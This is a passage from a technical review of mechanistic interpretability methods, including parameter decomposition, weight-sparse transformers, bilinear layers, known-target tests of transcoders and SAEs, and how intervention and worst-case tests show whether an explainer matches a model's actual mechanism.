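Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. When they increased the capacity of a smaller run fourfold or eightfold, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the number of transcoder features in use rose almost in proportion to dictionary size.

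Unlike transcoders, the method also covers attention layers. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most subcomponents were spread over several attention heads, the parallel parts of attention that researchers often treat as units. One subcomponent had a large role in attending to recent tokens across heads, and removing it greatly reduced that attention.

For a given number of active units, the decomposition preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way. This advantage disappeared when all the methods had the same training objective, although the decomposition's performance depended less on whether the test conditions matched those used in training. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to about 2.94, roughly the loss it had after 12% of its original training.

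The decomposition is also less robust than its objective requires. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because unused parts of a network always produce a little noise that an optimiser can exploit. They leave open how much robustness an explanation needs.

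How the subcomponents outside a graph are treated can change the explanation considerably. In one example, the model had to close an angled bracket. A graph of 14 subcomponents gave the right answer when all the others were turned off, but failed completely when an optimiser chose which of them to turn back on. For a closely related prediction, the graph found using such attacks had 162 subcomponents.

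Sharing the target's form doesn't explain the target's nonlinearities either. If two subcomponents contribute 2 and −1 to the input of a ReLU neuron, the neuron outputs 1. On their own, they would produce outputs of 2 and 0, so their separate effects don't add up to the actual output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show which subcomponents influence which others but don't show the functions that connect them.

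In another experiment, changing the output direction of one subcomponent made the model complete every emoticon with a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, even though the behaviour had been deliberately chosen because it had a few dedicated subcomponents.

### Larger models and narrower questions

Two more recent methods reduce the computation required. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only what the model uses for chosen inputs and assign everything else to one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that decomposing the whole model had required. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other text.

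Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, scaled parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B by learning activation features together with the weight components that read and write them. They point out that the weights alone do not determine a unique decomposition. For example, a matrix that copies two coordinates can be split along the original axes or any rotated pair. Using activation features to choose among these options makes the problem better defined, but the result then depends on assumptions about features, which earlier parameter decomposition had largely avoided.

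### Training a sparse target

Researchers can train a network to have simple parts instead of searching for them in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then removed as many units as possible while keeping performance on 20 simple tasks. The resulting circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

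One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and it can do the task when every other unit is held at its average value. Removing circuits like this one severely damages performance.

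Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. In 40 tokens they average 0.05, so the model fails to treat the list as nested. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. They could also cause errors by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment.

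Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match frontier models. The circuits for harder tasks still contain units with several roles. The model in *Sparse Transformer* is meant as a controlled testbed for interpretability research.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they use the same circuit, because they could count brackets in some other way that also becomes less accurate as lists get longer.

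Gao and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with fitted maps between their activations at every stage. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

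In this arrangement, the sparse model is again an explainer, with its own connections and a fitted map to the target. As with steering, the interventions show that the map picks out directions that affect the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes them through the same few connections as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Some findings from weight-sparse models do not carry over to dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models one at a time, but could not do this in dense models. Sparsity may change what kind of explanation is possible, as well as its length. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) measures how sparsity affects the claims one would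 make about a model's circuits, using one architecture trained at five levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 90% zeros.

### Layers that multiply

A different way to make the target readable is to change its nonlinearity. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) proposes layers of the form

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This is a gated layer without the activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to analyse such a layer from its weights alone. Any chosen output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, so one can write it as xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric matrix. Standard linear algebra then gives

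xᵀBx = Σ λᵢ (qᵢ · x)²

with perpendicular directions qᵢ of length 1. Each direction contributes independently of the others, and λᵢ determines how strongly and with which sign.

For a single product of two inputs, x₁x₂, this gives the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with λ equal to 1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU transcoder needs many units to approximate the same sum and difference, but here two terms represent the product exactly. The ambiguity about how to scale the inputs also disappears, because only one choice makes the two directions perpendicular.

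Pearce and colleagues found that a few such directions captured interpretable structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. They also report that bilinear layers perform competitively, so using them should reduce performance much less than weight sparsity does.

The analysis applies only approximately to the gated layers in most current models. A strongly active neuron usually has a large positive g, and its output is close to the product gu. When g is negative, the gate is nearly closed. For g = −2 and u = 3, a neuron with the SiLU activation function outputs about −0.7, while the bilinear formula gives −6. A study of only strongly active neurons would rarely include such a case, so it could miss the inputs where the bilinear description is least accurate.

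## Tests that separate matching mechanisms from matching outputs

A wrong explainer can look right under a poorly chosen test, as when researchers check a bilinear description of a gated layer only on strongly active neurons. A good result is evidence about mechanism only to the extent that wrong explainers would have failed the same test. Researchers can check whether they would by applying the test to a system that is already understood.

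### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this for the standard methods of neuroscience. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand it at every level, from single transistors to the modules that decode instructions, store numbers and add them. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 transistors, and the map was accurate enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games as the chip's behaviours and each transistor as a neuron that "spikes" when it switches on.

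"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports removing transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. At most 385 others mattered for some games but not all. These belong to general circuits, such as adders, that one game happened to need, though the usual logic of a lesion study might label one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor". The lesion shows that the game depends on the part, but not what the part does.

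The other methods had similar problems. Some transistors' activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity, correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip holds results, but for one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Dimensionality reduction compressed the chip's activity into six signals, some of which followed its clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these signals don't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

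The chip differs from a brain in many ways, and Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game. They think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also never proposed a mechanism, such as an adder at a particular place, and tested it. Their results therefore show that these methods are poor at suggesting a mechanism, but provide less evidence about how well the methods could check one.

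### A language model with known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* applies a similar test to transcoders and SAEs. The target is a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token, so its output is a weighted sum of eight known vectors. The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, matched each true output vector to the most similar decoder direction, and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

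A cosine of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees. By comparison, 8,192 random directions in the layer's 256 dimensions would score roughly 0.24. The transcoder scored lower, at 0.564, on the input vectors, which determine when each neuron activates.

This transcoder had the target's functional form, with the same TopK rule, width and number of active units, so training could in principle have produced an exact copy. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, so neither a shared form nor a close fit guaranteed recovery of the neurons. A transcoder that kept 16 features instead of eight came slightly closer to the true output vectors, at 0.720.

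The average could mean that the transcoder partly recovered every neuron, or that it recovered some perfectly and missed others. About 3.5% of the target's neurons were almost never active, so no explainer could have learned them from the data, but that is too few to account for the gap. Neurons that are active only occasionally may account for more of it, because they contribute little to the reconstruction error.

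If a method recovered these neurons, that would be a reason to trust it on similar targets, but weaker evidence about large language models, which are not constrained to use eight neurons at a time. A failure is more informative than a success, because the target meets the assumptions of both methods. *Sparse Transformer* reports that the SAE scored below 0.47 in every setting tested, even though each output was a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed list.

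### Recovering states without their dynamics

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations are a good known target for explainers that change over time. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) simulated the equations and trained models only on current and voltage, as if recording from an axon. The training data excluded the gating variables n, m and h.

Their main model has several hidden variables, each of which moves towards a resting value at a rate that depends on the voltage. Products of powers of these variables control the currents. When the model has at least three hidden variables and two such currents, it includes the Hodgkin–Huxley equations as a special case, so it too has the right functional form.

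After training, the researchers froze the model and fitted a map from its hidden variables and the voltage to n, m and h. When the simulated experimenter controlled the voltage, this map recovered m with an R² above 0.99. But the voltage alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976, because m reacts so fast that the voltage at any moment nearly determines it.

Zang and colleagues then checked whether the recovered m also changed at the right rate. They used the same map and the chain rule to convert the model's rates of change into rates for the gates. On the same data points, the R² for the rate of change of m was only 0.271 with three hidden variables, 0.303 with five and 0.109 with six.

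A small error in a fast variable can mean a large error in its rate of change. Suppose m is 0.59 and is moving towards 0.60 with a time constant of 0.2 milliseconds. Its rate of change is

(0.60 − 0.59) / 0.2 = 0.05 per millisecond

If the map gives 0.58 instead, the error of 0.01 hardly affects the R² for m. But the Hodgkin–Huxley equation gives a rate of 0.1 at that value, twice the correct rate. The model's own dynamics can also differ from the equation at the decoded value. The two errors can cancel or add up, so models that recover m equally well can vary greatly in how well they describe its dynamics.

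The test can be passed. When the researchers applied it to the true gating variables, the R² was 0.995 after a linear transformation had disguised them and 0.970 after a nonlinear one. A model could still fail because of the map, since a map can have accurate values and inaccurate slopes, but neither more flexible maps nor a different type of model closed the gap. The best predictor in the study, a general-purpose sequence model, recovered m with an R² of 0.993 but the rate of change of m with only 0.406.

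Two further models show how changing the experiment can expose wrong dynamics. Both learned explicit equations, but only one model's equations included the experimenter's input. The two models recovered the gates about equally well under new conditions, with R² values of 0.735 and 0.740. When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the equations with the input predicted rates of change with an R² of 0.63, while those without it did worse than a constant guess. All of these results come from one simulated cell with fixed parameters, but they clearly show that an explainer can contain the right information and still get the process wrong.

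### Why interventions are stronger evidence

A result supports one mechanism over another only if it would have been less likely under the other. Fitting adjusts an explainer until it predicts well, even if its mechanism is wrong, so a good fit is likely either way. An explainer with the wrong mechanism is more likely to fail on held-out interventions and off-distribution inputs, because it wasn't fitted to them.

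Suppose the odds that an explainer has the right mechanism are even, and that an explainer with the right mechanism passes every test. If nine in ten wrong explainers also pass a test on familiar inputs, passing it raises the odds only to 10 to 9. If only one in ten wrong explainers passes an intervention test, passing it raises the odds to 10 to 1. Intervention tests used unusually strong distractors to distinguish the ReLU networks from the tanh networks, and an input of all zeros to reveal the lookup table in the XOR example.

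*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, gives an example from medicine. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so an algorithm could use the headaches to predict the relief. If patients then take a painkiller, the headaches go away but the relief remains, and the prediction fails. According to the essay, a proposed causal mechanism must hold up under such interventions, but researchers also have to measure and manipulate its parts.

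Failure on unusual inputs is harder to interpret than success, because an explainer that describes the right operation can still make large errors there. If the target computes 2x and the explainer computes 2.1x, both multiply by a constant, but the error grows from 0.1 at x = 1 to 10 at x = 100.

### Mechanisms that agree on every input

Different mechanisms can give the same output for every input, as the two orders of addition do. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a harder case with noisy units. One network has four recurrently connected units, and the other is a chain without loops. Two time steps after any input, each output has the same probability in both networks, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that moment can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network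 after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four.

More generally, He and colleagues show that a test which is sure to confirm a true claim about a mechanism needs, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. Here α is the accepted risk of confirming a false claim, and D* is the information each trial provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. For α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3, so a D* of 0.03 means at least 100 trials. If D* is zero, as it is for the outputs of these two networks, more data cannot help.

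Trained language models can also behave alike but differ internally. In one study, researchers compared GPT-2 small with five models with the same architecture but different random seeds. All six were at least 98.9% accurate at completing sentences that name two people and end just as one of them gives something to the other, so that the next word should be the recipient's name. The researchers then used interchange interventions on attention heads to make each model give the answer for a different sentence. To succeed more than 90% of the time, they had to swap three heads in GPT-2 small but only two in each of the others. However, these counts depend on the threshold. At 95%, the count for one model went from two to three and back during training.

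Researchers may also be able to compare two mechanisms without describing either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether two models implement the same algorithm and reports that it was well calibrated on a simple task with a known answer.

### Limits of intervention tests

As with the simulated accounts of decision-making, interventions help only if the explainer can express the mechanism. Tolle and colleagues also trained linear and nonlinear explainers on interventions in a simulated neuron whose activity repeats in a cycle. Both kinds identified which stimulation channel affected which variable, but the linear ones replaced the cycle with a spiral. An explainer can therefore get the wiring of its inputs right but the nonlinearity wrong. Tolle and colleagues' theorem for separating the hidden variables also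 requires that, for every pair, some intervention acts on one and not the other.

Interventions also disturb the rest of the network. To test a circuit in a language model, researchers usually replace every signal from outside it, so the remaining components receive inputs they would not normally get. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether this distorts the standard faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model's output probabilities. They compared circuits of equal size on this score and on how often each gave the full model's answer on new prompts (or, on one task, a correct answer).

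The two measures often disagreed. In pairs of circuits found by four automated methods, the circuit with the better score did worse on the second measure 13.2% to 24.4% of the time, depending on the method. Those tests replaced signals with ones from other prompts. Replacing them with zeros could make the score much less reliable. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, the score then favoured the worse of two hand-altered circuits in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, the favoured circuit gave a correct year 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

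When Geng and colleagues restored some of the model's original signals, 96 of 100 selected errors of this kind disappeared. The artificial inputs therefore contribute to the problem, but they may not fully explain it. The two measures would sometimes disagree anyway, because a small change in probabilities can flip the top answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. The second measure also replaces signals outside the circuit, so it doesn't test the mechanism directly either.

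### Worst-case bounds

Every test so far samples some inputs and leaves the others unchecked. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a guarantee for every point in a region. A transcoder TC is δ-equivalent to an MLP layer on a set H of activation vectors if

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. No coordinate of the transcoder's output is then wrong by more than δ anywhere in H. For an SAE, the condition compares h with its reconstruction.

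The value of δ means little without the set of inputs it covers. For example, the four-unit network that levels off at 1 matches |x| with δ = 0 for inputs between −1 and 1, but with δ = 0.5 for inputs between −1.5 and 1.5.

To build the set for a sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activation vectors at one word under many paraphrases and took the smallest box that contained them all. A box has infinitely many points, so they calculated a range that must contain every possible error. A crude version of this calculation bounds each term of 2 ReLU(x) − x separately. For x between −1 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1, so the result must lie between −1 and 3. The actual range is 0 to 1, so the bound is valid but loose. The calculated range gives an upper bound on the smallest valid δ, and a search for points with large errors gives a lower bound.

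In GPT-2, the gap between explainer and target was substantial in every layer and grew in later layers. The lower bound also grew, so loose calculations can't fully explain the increase. The SAE for layer 1 had a typical δ below 1, but GPT-2's own activations changed by similar amounts within the box, so this bound doesn't guarantee that the SAE would reflect such a change. Transcoders generally had larger gaps than SAEs, as expected given their harder task. Retraining the SAE for layer 6 to keep the calculated range small cut its upper bound by about 90% and slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

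The box includes combinations of coordinates that no text produces, so a large gap may overstate the problem. Even a small gap doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because the definition compares only outputs. For example, the two networks for |x| are δ-equivalent with δ = 0 on every set, but they respond differently when a unit is switched off.

### Features under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff also tested whether the same features stay active when the wording changes. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the change using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists with ten features in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

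They used three kinds of paraphrase: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the content words before the chosen word, and having a language model rewrite the sentence. Across layers, the index averaged 0.37, 0.18 and 0.13 respectively for GPT-2's SAEs, and 0.79, 0.62 and 0.54 for its transcoders. With a single synonym, the SAEs kept about 11 of their top 20 features and the transcoders about 18. These figures are for the worst points that a search found in each box, so actual paraphrases may change fewer features.

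GPT-2's transcoders had more stable features than its SAEs, even though their outputs were generally less accurate. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs' features were more stable. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since an explainer with the same features active on every input would get the maximum stability score of 1.

The larger difficulty is that GPT-2's behavior can change too. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. If GPT-2 processes the new sentence differently, a faithful explainer should show different features. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and think it explains much of the instability that remained after retraining.

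A fairer test would compare the change in the explainer with the change in the target. A bound on δ already limits how far the two can differ. If a transcoder is δ-equivalent to its layer on a set that contains both h and h′, then

‖[TC(h′) − TC(h)] − [MLP(h′) − MLP(h)]‖∞ ≤ 2δ

When δ is small compared with the change in the target, the transcoder's output must change in nearly the same way. The transcoder could still do this by switching to different features, and we need an intervention to find out whether the target makes a corresponding switch.

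### Comparison of the tests

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on held-out data | Accurate predictions for similar inputs | Wrong predictions for familiar inputs |
| Recovery of a known target | The method works on targets of that kind | The method can miss a mechanism even in favourable conditions |
| Decoding of hidden states | The explainer contains the information | The information is missing, or the map cannot extract it |
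| Rates of change | The states also evolve correctly in the conditions tested | The dynamics or the slopes of the map are wrong |
| Off-distribution inputs | The explainer computes the same function over a wider range | The function differs there, perhaps only because a small error has grown |
| Interventions on internal parts | The matched parts have the same effects | A step is wrong, the parts are badly matched, or the intervention disturbed something else |
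| δ-equivalence | No output error exceeds δ anywhere in the set | A high lower bound means a real error in the set; a high upper bound may only be loose |
| Stable features under paraphrase | The explanation doesn't depend on small changes in wording | The explainer is unstable, or the target itself has changed |
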